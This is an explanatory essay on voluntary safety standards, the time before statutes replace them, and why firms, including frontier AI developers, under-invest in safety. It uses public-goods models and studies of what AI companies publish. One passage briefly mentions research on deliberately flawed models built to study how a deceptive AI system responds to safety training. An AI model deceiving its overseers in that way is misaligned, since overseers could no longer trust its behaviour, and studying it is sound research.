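# When Law Replaces Voluntary Safety Standards, and Why Firms Under-Invest in Safety

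## Voluntary standards, statutes and the time between them

A voluntary safety standard is a safety rule that firms adopt without being legally required to. Trade associations write such rules for their members, companies write them for themselves, and governments sometimes persuade a group of firms to sign one. In some industries, a legislature later passes a statute requiring what the firms had promised, or something stricter. Much of the research on voluntary standards comes from environmental policy, because voluntary programmes are most widespread there (Potoski and Prakash, *Green Clubs*, 2013). Questions about voluntary standards and the statutes that may follow them now also arise for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability.

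### Public goods and free riding

The usual explanation of why firms need a common rule starts from the economics of public goods. A public good is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can easily keep others from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives a streetlight as an example. If Bob pays for a lamp outside his house, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from walking home by its light, and her use of it leaves him no less light.

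Some goods have only one of the two properties. It is hard to keep boats out of a fishery, but a fish caught by one boat is no longer available to the others. Many people can watch a film together, but the cinema can turn away anyone without a ticket. Economists call goods like this club goods. Technology and law can change which category a good belongs to. Radio broadcasts were once a public good, but digital technology has made it possible to exclude people who do not pay.

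Sally's lit walk home is also a positive externality. An externality is an effect of a transaction on someone who took no part in it, and the standard negative example is factory smoke. Public goods always create positive externalities, but not everything that creates a positive externality is a public good. Pollination, for example, is not a public good merely because a beekeeper's bees pollinate the orchard next door.

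The encyclopedia's worked example of a public good with two buyers fits the lamp well. The lamp costs 150 and is worth 100 to each neighbour, Bob and Sally, so together they value it at 200 and ought to buy it. If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. If neither pays, both stay at zero. Bob is better off not paying whatever Sally does, since he gains 100 instead of 25 if she pays, and gets zero instead of losing 50 if she doesn't. The same is true for Sally, so neither pays and they don't get the lamp.

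Free riding means benefiting from something others pay for without contributing to it. Strictly speaking, nobody on the dark street is free riding, because there is no lamp. Had the lamp cost 90, Bob might have bought it alone and Sally could have been a free rider. The outcome depends on the internalised share, the part of the total benefit that goes to whoever pays. Bob's share is 100 out of 200, which is enough to cover a lamp costing 90 but not one costing 150. For a firm, the internalised share is the part of a safety measure's total benefit that the firm receives when it pays for the measure.

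Free riding is a kind of collective action problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* defines these as cases where every member of a group would be better off if all did something than if none did, but conflicting interests threaten to leave everyone worse off. A coordination problem is milder because the parties' interests don't conflict. Two friends who want to meet but go to different churches lack only information. Firms choosing a common plug shape are mostly in the same position, and need to talk to each other. Firms that would each save money by skipping a safety test still have that incentive after they talk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds a "classic free-rider problem" of this kind among frontier AI firms that are rational and purely self-interested.

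A contribution can be money or restraint. Some people volunteer for military service, and others pollute less. A firm can pay for more tests or hold back a product that failed them.

Small groups also cooperate more easily than large ones. David Hume observed in 1739–40 that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each sees that the project will fail if he does not do his part, but that a thousand neighbours cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the others. A concentrated industry, in which a few firms account for most of the output or risk, is more like the two neighbours.

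*Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (De Neufville, 2021) summarises a review by De Neufville and Seth Baum that sorts solutions to collective action problems into government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by the group. The review concludes that none of them solves every such problem. A voluntary standard is mostly an attempt at self-organisation, though governments are often involved.

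### Kinds of standard and kinds of rule

A standard is voluntary if the law does not require firms to follow it. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, which ANSI's *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022) reproduces, calls a document a "standard" if compliance is not mandatory and a "technical regulation" if it is. Potoski and Prakash likewise count a programme as voluntary if the state does not require firms to join, even if customers or campaigners press them hard to do so.

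The pressure often comes from the state itself. The background threat is the prospect that government will legislate if firms do not restrain themselves, and firms forestall when they restrain themselves to head off a stricter law. Many political scientists call this "preemption", but in American law federal preemption means that federal law displaces state law. Forestalling is a common motive. Harrison, in *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*, cites a European Commission survey in which roughly two thirds of industry respondents named the chance to avoid or postpone regulation as the most important benefit of voluntary environmental agreements.

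Voluntary standards differ in who writes them and who can change them. A company's own policy, such as the AI developer Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is the easiest to change because the company needs no one else's consent. An industry code, such as the chemical industry's Responsible Care, binds the firms that wrote it a little more tightly. Potoski and Prakash point out that a shared programme's rules may be harder to change than one firm's policy. The International Organization for Standardization deliberately makes change harder by requiring a three-quarters majority of its voting members to alter a standard. A government-brokered pledge adds the government as a party. In 2023, for example, the White House secured eight commitments from what became a group of 15 AI companies, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

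Börkey and Lévêque (1998) classify voluntary approaches differently in *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union*. They group company policies and industry codes as "unilateral commitments" and divide approaches involving government into two types. In a public scheme, an agency writes the terms and firms choose whether to accept them; in a negotiated agreement, the government and firms bargain over the terms. Harrison places negotiated agreements closest to regulation, because the government firmly expects compliance. A few are legally binding contracts, which blurs the boundary with regulation.

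Binding rules include statutes enacted by a legislature and regulations issued by an agency. An agency can issue a regulation without a new legislative vote, but only under powers it already has. In the United States, agencies get those powers from statutes and may not exceed them, as the Office of the Federal Register's *The Rulemaking Process* (2013) explains. Regulations within those powers have the force of law, although Congress can amend or repeal them, as the Congressional Research Service (2014) notes.

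The remaining kind is a court-enforced duty, such as the duty to take reasonable care, which a judge applies after someone has been harmed. A voluntary standard can acquire legal weight through such a duty without legislation. Wildeford explains in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do, so omitting a precaution that most of an industry has adopted can count against a firm. The effect varies by country. Börkey and Lévêque report that Responsible Care's codes could influence a verdict in Canada but had no influence on French courts.

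### Four ways a voluntary standard fails

Suppose ten makers of camping stoves draw up a code requiring every stove to have a valve that cuts off the gas when the flame dies. The code could fail in four ways. Only four makers might sign it. All ten might sign, but three might leave the valve out of their cheapest models. All ten might comply, but the code might allow valves that close too slowly to stop a tent from filling with gas. Or the code might work for some years, until the trade association makes the valve optional on small stoves.

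Too few firms join a voluntary standard when membership costs more than it brings in. Members typically gain a reputation through a badge that only they may display, which makes the badge a club good even where the safety behind it is a public good. A more demanding standard makes the badge worth more but also costs more to meet, so it tends to attract fewer members. Coglianese and Nash, in *Government Clubs*, treat this tension between attracting members and upholding standards as inherent in all such clubs, and study how the US Environmental Protection Agency manages it in its programmes.

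Non-compliance is a separate problem. *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, a comparison of more than 400 programmes worldwide, finds that weak monitoring and enforcement let members shirk even when the standards are strict. Potoski and Prakash list three explanations for shirking. Members may face no audit or penalty, they may not feel bound by a shared norm, or they may lack the staff and knowledge to comply, which is more likely in small firms. Audits with penalties address the first cause but do little for a small firm that doesn't know how to meet the standard.

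A standard that requires too little is harder to spot, because its members can comply fully. Börkey and Lévêque found that typical industry codes set qualitative aims instead of numerical targets, and that many appeared to publicise measures that were profitable anyway. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* makes a similar criticism of an AI company's policy.

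Because reputations change slowly, the sponsors of a standard can earn a name for strictness and then quietly weaken the rules while that name lasts. In AI, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), developers revise their commitments unilaterally, and competition erodes those commitments. Some firms don't join a standard because they fear the opposite, that sponsors will tighten the rules once members have spent money on complying and leaving would be expensive. A sponsor that wants members therefore has reason to limit its own power to weaken or tighten the rules.

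The choice of remedy depends on the kind of failure. A statute that covers all ten stove makers ends the problem of too few members on the day it takes effect. But if the legislature copies the industry's specification, the valve will still be slow, and without inspectors the three makers may go on leaving it out.

### Why people disagree about failure

Suppose stove fires fall from 100 a year to 80 in the five years after the code begins. Makers were already moving to safer burners, so the figure would have been 85 without any code. A law requiring a fast valve would have brought it down to 60. Annual fires are therefore 20 lower than in the reference year before the code, five lower than under business as usual, and 20 higher than under the alternative policy, the law. The example is invented, but the three comparisons are Harrison's. Only the reference year is easy to observe. She also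 notices a double standard, in which critics measure regulation against perfect compliance and efficiency while advocates of voluntary programmes count any gain on the present as a success. When the real choice is between a code and a law, the comparison with the law is the relevant one, but it has the least evidence available.

Because firms choose whether to join a voluntary standard, it is hard to estimate what members would have done without it. Those that join may be the firms that found the precaution cheap and would have taken it anyway, so comparing them with non-members would overstate the standard's effect. The comparison can also understate the effect, if members are the firms with the most still to gain and would otherwise have done less than non-members. Harrison thinks overstatement is more likely where a programme offers no subsidy.

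The data needed to evaluate voluntary agreements often do not exist. A 1997 European Commission study cited by Harrison looked at 137 agreements and found that 118 did not require firms to report their monitoring results and 47 required no monitoring at all. Evaluators then rely on what they can observe, such as better relations between business and government, but it is disputed whether these lead to less pollution. It also matters who does the evaluating. Harrison compares a trade association that assesses its own code to students who write and grade their own exam.

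The OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy*, which drew on a number of case studies, concluded that the environmental effectiveness of such approaches is often questionable and their economic efficiency generally low. That conclusion concerns environmental results and cost, but a firm that signed a code to forestall a law may be well satisfied if the code changed nothing and delayed legislation by ten years. Wildeford sees another purpose in company policies and government-brokered pledges. He treats them as stages on a common path to law, in which firms find out which practices are workable before a legislature codifies them. On that view, a statute that takes over a code may show that the code served its purpose, so replacement by law is not in itself evidence that a voluntary standard failed.

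### Three measures of time

The time law takes to replace a voluntary standard can be measured in at least three ways. The life of a standard runs from its adoption to the enactment of a binding rule on the same matter. The response lag runs from the first well-documented failure of the standard to that enactment. The phase-in runs from enactment until the duty can be enforced.

Suppose the stove makers adopt their code in March 2001. In June 2009, a public inquiry into a fatal fire finds that three of the ten have been leaving out the valve. The legislature enacts a statute in September 2012, and inspectors can fine offenders from January 2015.

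| Measure | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life of the standard | March 2001 | September 2012 | 11 years 6 months |
| Response lag | June 2009 | September 2012 | 3 years 3 months |
| Phase-in | September 2012 | January 2015 | 2 years 4 months |

Fines first became possible 13 years and 10 months after the code was adopted. A campaigner can correctly say that the industry policed itself for more than eleven years, and a minister can correctly say that parliament acted within about three years of learning the facts, but someone who bought a stove without a valve in 2014 may not care about either figure.

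The response lag is the easiest to dispute, because its starting point depends on what counts as well documented. Suppose a consumer magazine had tested stoves in May 2006 and found two brands without the valve, and the makers had denied it. If those tests count, the lag nearly doubles, to 6 years and 4 months. If the legislature had acted without any documented failure, there would be a life and a phase-in but no response lag.

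The date of enactment can also be unclear. If the statute had only told an agency to write a valve rule, and the agency had issued it in November 2013, the life of the code would arguably be 12 years and 8 months. The later dates are at least easy to find for American regulations. Publication in the Federal Register, the government's daily record of rules and notices, gives both the date of issuance and the effective date, according to the Office of the Federal Register. Court-enforced duties fit this scheme badly. If a judge in 2010 had held one maker negligent for omitting a valve that its competitors fitted, that maker would have owed damages for a stove it had already sold, with no phase-in.

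Some voluntary codes have not been replaced by a statute, so their age so far is only the minimum time they will last. A study that averages only the lifespans of replaced codes will tend to underestimate how long voluntary standards last.

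## Why firms spend too little on safety

An AI developer's safety spending produces several goods at once, and different people benefit from each, whereas the street lamp in the earlier example is a single good with a single price.

### Three goods under one name

One of these goods is knowledge. Suppose a developer finds a way to train a chatbot to refuse requests for help with weapons. The method is non-rival, because other developers can use it without leaving less for the inventor. It is only partly excludable, because the developer can keep it secret for a while but probably not forever. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the University of Oxford and elsewhere, notes that intellectual property can restrict such advances for a time, but they usually end up influencing the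 whole field. Once the method is published, other developers and their customers benefit too. The inputs, though, are ordinary private goods, since an engineer who spends a year on safety cannot spend that year on a new product.

Safety spending also lowers the chance of a catastrophe, such as an epidemic that someone starts with a model's help. This protection is a pure public good. Nobody can limit it to those who paid for it, and it covers people who have never used a chatbot. The developer's owners and staff are only a tiny fraction of the people who benefit.

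AI developers also share a reputation. If one developer's model causes a serious accident, customers and legislators may turn against every developer, including the careful ones. A good reputation benefits only the industry's members, but among them it behaves like a public good, because a careless firm benefits as much as a careful one unless the others can expel it or deny it a badge. Chemical makers have the same problem. Firms can also improve their reputation through advertising, so protecting it does not necessarily make anyone safer.

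These differences affect whether a developer publishes a safety discovery. Keeping it secret preserves an advantage over rivals but leaves their models as dangerous as before. A developer therefore has a reason to publish if it fears a catastrophe from someone else's model or a scandal that would damage the whole industry.

### How large the shortfall is

A small model shows why firms spend too little on safety. Let G be everyone's total spending on safety, in units that cost 1 each, and let the benefit to society be V ln(1 + G), where ln is the natural logarithm and V represents how much is at stake. An extra unit adds V/(1 + G) to the benefit, so each unit is worth less than the one before. Society should keep spending until an extra unit is worth what it costs, which happens when V/(1 + G) = 1. Society's best total is therefore G = V − 1.

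A firm with internalised share s counts only that share of the gain. It stops spending when sV/(1 + G) = 1, which gives G = sV − 1. If sV is less than 1, the firm spends nothing.

Suppose V is 100 and ten equal firms together receive 20% of the benefit, or 2% each. These numbers, and those derived from them below, are illustrative.

| Who decides | Share of the benefit counted | Total safety spending |
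|---|---|---|
| Society | 100% | 99 |
| The industry, acting as one | 20% | 19 |
| Ten equal firms, each acting alone | 2% each | 1 |

The last row is a total for all ten firms. G includes what rivals spend, so once the total reaches 1, any single firm would gain less from another unit than the unit costs. If the firms split the total evenly, each spends 0.1.

All ten firms would do better if together they spent 19. Each would pay 1.9 and come out about 4.1 ahead, compared with about 1.3 when each acts alone. But a firm that paid nothing while the other nine kept paying would come out about 5.8 ahead, so each is tempted to let the others pay, as Bob and Sally were with the lamp.

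The shortfall therefore has two parts, which need different remedies. Ten firms acting separately spend 18 units less than they would choose as a group, because each ignores how its spending benefits the other nine. A voluntary standard could close that gap if all ten obeyed it. The remaining 80 units are missing because the industry receives only a fifth of the benefit. Purely self-interested firms would not agree to spend those units, since even a united industry would stop at 19. Closing this second gap requires changing what firms gain or lose from safety, such as through a statute with fines, liability for harm to outsiders, or a subsidy.

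The formula is a simple version of what Cornes and Hartley (2006) call the canonical model of voluntary contributions to a public good. The sizes of the two gaps depend heavily on the assumed shares, which are hard to measure for a harm that hasn't happened. The order of the three totals is less sensitive to those shares, because it requires only that each firm receives part of the industry's benefit and that the industry receives part of society's. The model leaves out the race to release products first, and a different number of firms would give a different total.

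### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

So far we have assumed that the spending of different firms adds up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had traditionally made the same assumption about all public goods, and that it is often false. He described two alternatives, a weakest-link rule, under which everyone gets the smallest amount that any one contributor provides, and a best-shot rule, under which everyone gets the largest.

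AI safety work includes all three cases. Searching for flaws in models is close to the total-effort case if developers share what they find, because each extra tester adds to the common list. Preventing chatbots from helping with weapons is closer to the weakest-link case. Someone who wants such help can try every chatbot and use the one with the weakest safeguards, so strict refusals at nine developers achieve little if the tenth is lax. A new technique for proving mathematically that a system will stay within set limits would be a best-shot case, because only one developer has to find it, and once it is published, a second, inferior technique adds little.

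The ten firms face a different problem in each case. The table shows the level of protection everyone ends up with, calculated with the same formula and shares.

| Case | Ten firms acting alone | The industry, acting as one | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 1 | 19 | 99 |
| Weakest link | 1 at best | 1 | 9 |
| Best shot | 1 | 19 | 99 |

In the weakest-link case, all ten firms must pay to raise the lowest level by one unit, so a unit of protection costs 10 instead of 1. The industry would want a level of only 1, which the firms can reach without enforcement. A firm that cut its own spending would lower the minimum and lose protection itself, so it has nothing to gain from free riding. Free riding is a much worse problem in the best-shot case. One firm pays 1 and has a net gain of about 0.4, while the nine that pay nothing gain about 1.4 each, so every firm would rather wait for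 another to pay.

Experiments support this ordering. The economists Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. Their experiments, in which participants chose one after another, strongly confirmed both predictions. The economists offered this as one reason people free ride far less than traditional theory predicts.

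But the good result for weakest links depends on the firms being alike. Suppose one of the ten gets only 1% of the benefit, perhaps because it is about to leave the business. It does best by spending nothing, and everybody's protection then falls to zero whatever the other nine do. Such a firm is also unlikely to join a voluntary standard, so a law that covers every developer is especially useful for weakest-link work. A best shot needs only one well-funded team, and a research grant might produce it sooner than a law would.

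Real cases often lie between the extremes. Cornes (2007) analyses "weaker link" and "better shot" goods, in which low and high contributions, respectively, have more effect than the rest but don't determine the outcome alone. Weapons safeguards may be a weaker-link good, since some attackers will give up before they find the laxest developer.

### The case that firms already have reason enough

Many firms spend heavily on safety without any agreement. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all listed the developer OpenAI as their affiliation, explain why in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. Customers who can see that a product is dangerous avoid it or pay less for it. An accident damages the maker's reputation, exposes it to lawsuits and may bring burdensome regulation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years has reason to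 consider these consequences in advance. If markets worked well and everyone had perfect information, companies would invest the socially optimal amount in safety.

The drug industry makes this argument more persuasive. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and her co-authors think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces have made these companies bear more of the cost of failures. They also concede that being first may be worth less than people assume, because later entrants can learn from a pioneer's research and mistakes. If so, a company loses less by taking more time over safety. Many people who work at companies also care about what their products do.

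Some safety methods also improve the product. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers that people would rate highly. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more helpful, so a developer would pay for it even without caring about safety.

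Suppose each firm recovers half of its safety spending through sales won from careless rivals. Each unit then costs the firm only 0.5, and by the formula the ten firms, each acting alone, spend 3 in total instead of 1. Liability that doubled each firm's share of the benefit, from 2% to 4%, would have the same effect. To reach the industry's preferred 19 through sales alone, firms would have to recover 90% of their spending, and to reach society's 99 they would have to recover 98%. Safety work that pays for itself has no shortfall, but for other safety work, partial rewards help and still leave most of the shortfall in place.

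Askell and colleagues doubt that the rewards for safety are strong enough in AI. Customers cannot easily judge the safety of a complex model, so they cannot reward it. A buyer can find out in minutes whether a chatbot is rude, but not whether it would help a determined attacker. Much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product, such as a defendant whom a court's risk-scoring software rates incorrectly. Some harm is too diffuse to attribute to one company, like a general loss of trust in what people read online. A catastrophe could cost more than a company or its insurer could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit stops growing once damages exceed the company's assets.

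Safeguards against the misuse of facial recognition cost money, and a company that is not liable for the misuse may not recover that money. Microsoft asked for regulation requiring companies to invest in reducing the risks. A firm willing to pay for safety can still want a law, because the law makes its competitors pay too.

A catastrophe would also kill or ruin the developers, which gives them a strong reason to avoid it, but their own losses are a very small part of society's. The internalised share measures that part. Their self-interest matters more when the risk is very large. A well-informed founder would refuse a substantial chance of death for almost any profit, so a founder who accepts such a risk has probably underestimated it. As Askell and her co-authors note, an overconfident company can invest too little just because it misjudges its own system. Better testing and independent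 research would do more to correct that error than a fine, since a company that expects no accident does not expect to pay one.

### When competing firms can cooperate

Askell and colleagues say a developer cooperates if it keeps its investment in responsible development at an acceptable level, and defects if it lets that investment fall. Cooperating firms still compete on everything else. They assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

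Let p be the probability, in one firm's eyes, that the others will cooperate. The firm's payoff is a if all cooperate and b if it cooperates while the others defect. It gets c if it defects while the others cooperate, and d if all defect. Cooperating is rational when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

This inequality yields five conditions that favour cooperation:

- The firm trusts the others to cooperate, so p is high.
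- Cooperation by all is worth a lot, so a is high.
- A firm that cooperates alone loses little, so b is not too low.
- A firm that exploits the others' cooperation gains little, so c is low.
- Defection by all is costly, so d is low.

The ten-firm example shows that trust matters more in some cases than in others. In the total-effort case, suppose a firm pays 1.9 if it cooperates. If it defects, it pays 0.1 when the others defect and nothing when they cooperate. Its payoff is then about 4.1 if all the firms cooperate (a), 0.8 if it alone cooperates (b), 5.8 if it alone defects (c) and 1.3 if they all defect (d). Defecting is better whatever the others do. Complete trust is not enough, because even a firm that is certain the others will cooperate gains about 1.7 by defecting. An agreement would need a penalty or a lost benefit worth more than 1.7.

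In the weakest-link case, trust can be enough for firms to cooperate. If cooperating means paying 1 and defecting means paying nothing, a firm should cooperate when it is more than about 72% confident that all nine others will. Below that level, its payment is too likely to be wasted. Visits by outsiders, published decisions and other evidence of what rivals are doing could raise that confidence.

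Developers also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier than these single choices suggest. A firm that defects this year may find that nobody cooperates with it next year. But this threat is a weaker deterrent if progress is so fast that one lead could settle the competition, or if firms cannot tell whether a rival has defected. Agreements to develop AI responsibly are often too vague for firms to tell. A close contest also makes defection more tempting.

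Askell and her co-authors recommend four strategies: correcting false beliefs about AI development, doing joint research, opening development to more oversight, and rewarding high safety standards. Antitrust law limits how far competitors can cooperate on research, and firms can't be fully open because some information would help people misuse a system. Of the four, only stronger rewards and penalties directly address the total-effort case, where a firm gains by defecting even when it fully trusts the others.

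### What companies research and publish

If private rewards drive safety work, companies should do a lot of the work that improves products, pleases customers or satisfies regulators, and little that mainly benefits outsiders. Companies' published research offers a partial test of this prediction. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers into categories and asked how each kind of research would affect a company's reputation, its regulatory burden and the usefulness of its products.

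| Research | Papers | What the company might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Much more helpful products, fewer offensive answers |
| Interpretability: explaining a model's inner workings | 19 | Appeal to technical recruits, indirect help in building better models |
| Robustness to unusual inputs and attacks | 10 | Access to high-stakes markets |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Evidence for regulators and customers |
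| Reducing power-seeking | 3 | Little now, and possibly less capable products |
| Honest AI | 3 | More reliable products, though some of the work is very theoretical |
| Safety by design: alternatives to current methods | 2 | Little in the near term |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Easier compliance with privacy law |
| Deliberately flawed models built for study | 1 | Little, and possible legal trouble |
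| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | More useful agents, but unclear blame for failures |
| Controlling models that may be untrustworthy | 0 | Not summarised here |

The top of the table fits the private-rewards account well. Human feedback accounts for 39% of the papers and has the clearest commercial use. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour ready-to-use versions of it over speculative ones. At the bottom, they singled out three kinds of work with few or no papers: deliberately flawed models, interactions between AI systems, and safety by design. Companies seemed unlikely to gain much more incentive to do this work, and the researchers suggested that it might progress slowly without money or effort from governments, philanthropists, civil society or universities.

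Interpretability fits this pattern less well. It was the second-largest category even though its commercial benefits were indirect, and Anthropic wrote most of the papers. Delaney and his co-authors acknowledge that this may reflect Anthropic's values and history more than general corporate incentives. If so, a company's convictions can lead it to fund some safety research that commercial incentives would not, at least while it can afford to.

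Research on deliberately flawed models also shows a weakness in the argument from liability. Researchers build these models to learn, for example, how a deceptive system would respond to safety training. But if something goes wrong, a company is easier to find negligent when there is proof it knew how its products might be unsafe, so liability gives it a reason not to investigate. Safety evaluations have a similar problem, because a company that designs its own test has a reason to make it easy to pass.

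Paper counts are a poor measure of total spending. Companies keep some research secret, sometimes for good reasons. Publishing a defence against attacks on a model may help attackers, for example, so the count of ten robustness papers probably understates how much work companies do on robustness. The search also missed some relevant research, including Google DeepMind's tests of cooperation between AI agents.

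The more recent *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers from five companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. It used a broader definition of safety research, which included reliability and the effects of products in use. Safety made up 16% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 12% of the universities'. This is evidence against the claim that companies ignore safety. It doesn't show that they do enough, because the universities' share doesn't measure how much safety research society needs.

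Strauss and colleagues found that companies increasingly concentrated on shaping and testing models before release. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6% of the universities' papers. The companies produced just six papers on behavioural risks such as persuasion and flattery, and no paper in the whole sample covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. These figures are based on keywords in titles and abstracts, so they may miss papers that use other words. The companies hold the user records that such research needs, but its findings could hurt their sales or support a lawsuit against them.

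Strauss and his co-authors blame both commercial incentives and an ideology that emphasises extinction over everyday harm. Delaney found that companies had also published very little on several speculative questions that matter mainly for extreme risks, which makes it hard to accept ideology as the full explanation. The subjects that the two studies found neglected have little in common except that a company would gain little from publishing on them.

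Companies may also be sharing less knowledge. Strauss and his co-authors found some evidence that published generative AI research fell broadly between 2023 and 2024, and especially steeply at Google DeepMind, possibly for competitive reasons. This finding covers all generative AI research, not only safety research. If safety research followed the same path, companies could be spending more on it while other developers benefited less.

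*Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that, across the field as a whole, interpretability and related work fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. Robustness, defences, capability control and the study of threats together rose from 18% to 60%, while highly theoretical work on the foundations of agency almost disappeared. This shift towards the chatbots that companies were selling is consistent with commercial influence, but researchers could also have made it because chatbots were new and widely used. The figures are also drawn from academic conference papers and do not separate out company research.

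In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, graded seven AI developers. Grey and Segerie (2025) reproduce the grades in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. No company scored above a D for existential safety, the category that covers preparation for systems that match or exceed human abilities. The grades depend on the institute's judgement of what preparation is adequate, and they do not measure spending. But they suggest that companies with large safety research programmes can still be poorly prepared for a catastrophe, which is the harm the public-goods account predicts firms will neglect most.

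### AI safety as a global public good

Catastrophes can cross borders, so the society in the formula may be the whole world. Blomquist and colleagues point out that governments can then free ride much as firms do, each hoping to benefit from safety measures that others pay for. A government may also fear that a rival state will spend money on military AI instead of safety.

Large states may act anyway. The paper uses the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "privileged group", whose members gain enough from a public good to provide it whatever others do. In the illustrative formula, a government that counted 30% of the world's benefit would want spending of 29. That is more than the ten firms provide, and more than they would choose if they acted together, but far below the 99 that would be best for the world. A country can therefore have selfish reasons to pass a safety law that still leaves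 foreigners with too little protection.

Safety regulation in nuclear power, aviation and food began with local or national responses. American regulators tightened nuclear safety after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and those changes later contributed to international standards. The authors favour a similar order for AI, in which countries start with rules they can enforce themselves. But developers may respond by moving to places with laxer rules, leaving weakest-link problems unsolved.

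The paper also separates a public good from the tools that provide it. A low risk of catastrophe can be a public good even if the testing software, computing power and expertise behind it are private. Governments might therefore pay for shared tools or require their use without making public everything a developer knows.

The label can also mislead in other ways. Most of the danger may come from a handful of developers and states, and calling safety everyone's responsibility can make it easier for them to avoid theirs. The label might also discourage private investment, because a company has less reason to make discoveries if it expects to pay for them alone and then have to share them. Requiring publication could thus spread existing methods faster but slow the arrival of new ones, a serious drawback where progress depends on the single best effort.

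Safety and capability are also hard to separate. A better understanding of a model's inner workings can help its developer supervise it, but it can also help a rival build a stronger one. Companies can exploit this overlap by describing ordinary product improvements as safety work. Blomquist and her co-authors think some measures are easier to share without helping rivals build stronger models, including incident procedures, shutdown mechanisms and tools that detect harmful output. Research on making advanced systems do what people intend is much harder to share safely, because it may also make those systems more capable.

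## How voluntary standards are kept, and how they fail

A firm that breaks a voluntary standard usually breaks no law, so something other than a court has to make the promise worth keeping. In the earlier example of ten firms whose safety spending adds up, a firm gained about 1.7 by breaking its promise while the other nine kept theirs. Suppose the others catch such a firm with probability q, and it then loses an amount L. A firm that weighs only expected gains and losses will keep its promise if

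q × L > 1.7.

If the other firms catch only one cheat in ten, deterring cheating requires a loss of more than 17 for a firm that is caught, about four times what each firm gains from the whole agreement. Inspection raises the chance of being caught (q), expulsion and higher insurance premiums raise the loss (L), and publicity can raise both. A shared reputation and the threat of legislation give the other nine firms a reason to catch and punish cheats.

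### What holds a firm to its promise

Inspectors from rival firms know the trade. An engineer who builds camping stoves would find a missing gas valve in minutes, while a general auditor might only check that the paperwork mentions one. But these inspections work only if firms let competitors into their factories and the inspectors report what they find. A firm with trade secrets may keep visitors out of the rooms that most need inspecting, and an engineer whose own factory will be inspected next has a reason to be lenient.

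When firms publish their safety results, customers, neighbours and investors can punish poor performers, so a trade association needs no power over its members. This works only if outsiders can compare the figures and trust them. A membership badge can make the comparison harder, an effect King and Lenox (2000) call a "smoke screen" in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Firms acting separately would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn something about each firm from its response. Firms that all display the same badge look alike. After an accident, a careless member can even cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. Publicity can also hinder inspection, because managers will tell an inspector less if they expect their words to appear in a newspaper.

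Expulsion only hurts a firm that values its membership. Nash, who listed the environmental codes of American trade associations, notes that firms can enjoy many of an association's benefits, such as its lobbying, without joining. An association that expels a firm also loses the firm's fees and any influence over its conduct, and the firm's next accident will still damage the whole industry's reputation. Antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish one another. Large customers may have more power than the association. Chemical companies buy much of what other chemical companies make, and some scholars believe that the large ones use their orders to make suppliers comply. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, note that the only evidence for this is a few anecdotes.

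Insurers may be stricter than a firm's peers because their own money is at stake. They can charge careless firms more, make them pay the first part of any loss, or refuse to cover them. But an insured firm also has less to lose from an accident, so it may take less care, which economists call moral hazard. Insurance therefore reduces harm only if the insurer's checks prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for a company that underwrites AI risks, also lists ways the checks fail. Insurers that compete for customers may charge too little, settle for box-checking, or encourage firms to hide information that could lead to a lawsuit.

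Insurers also have to be able to tell a careful firm from a careless one, because a firm gains nothing from being careful if its insurer ignores the difference. In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Barnett and King quote a trade journal's report from the following February that underwriters had become wary of anything to do with chemicals, including operations that posed no hazard to the public.

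Firms often want a common standard because they share a reputation. Barnett and King cite earlier research which found that when one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that issued the recall. Nash observes that American trade associations have policed their members' environmental practices only in industries that citizens and government thought lacked self-control, were untrustworthy or were inherently unsafe.

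But advertising can also protect a reputation, and King and Lenox show why this matters by comparing chemical makers with fishermen. Fishermen who overfish run out of fish whatever the public thinks of them, while chemical makers that pollute too much suffer only if their reputation does.

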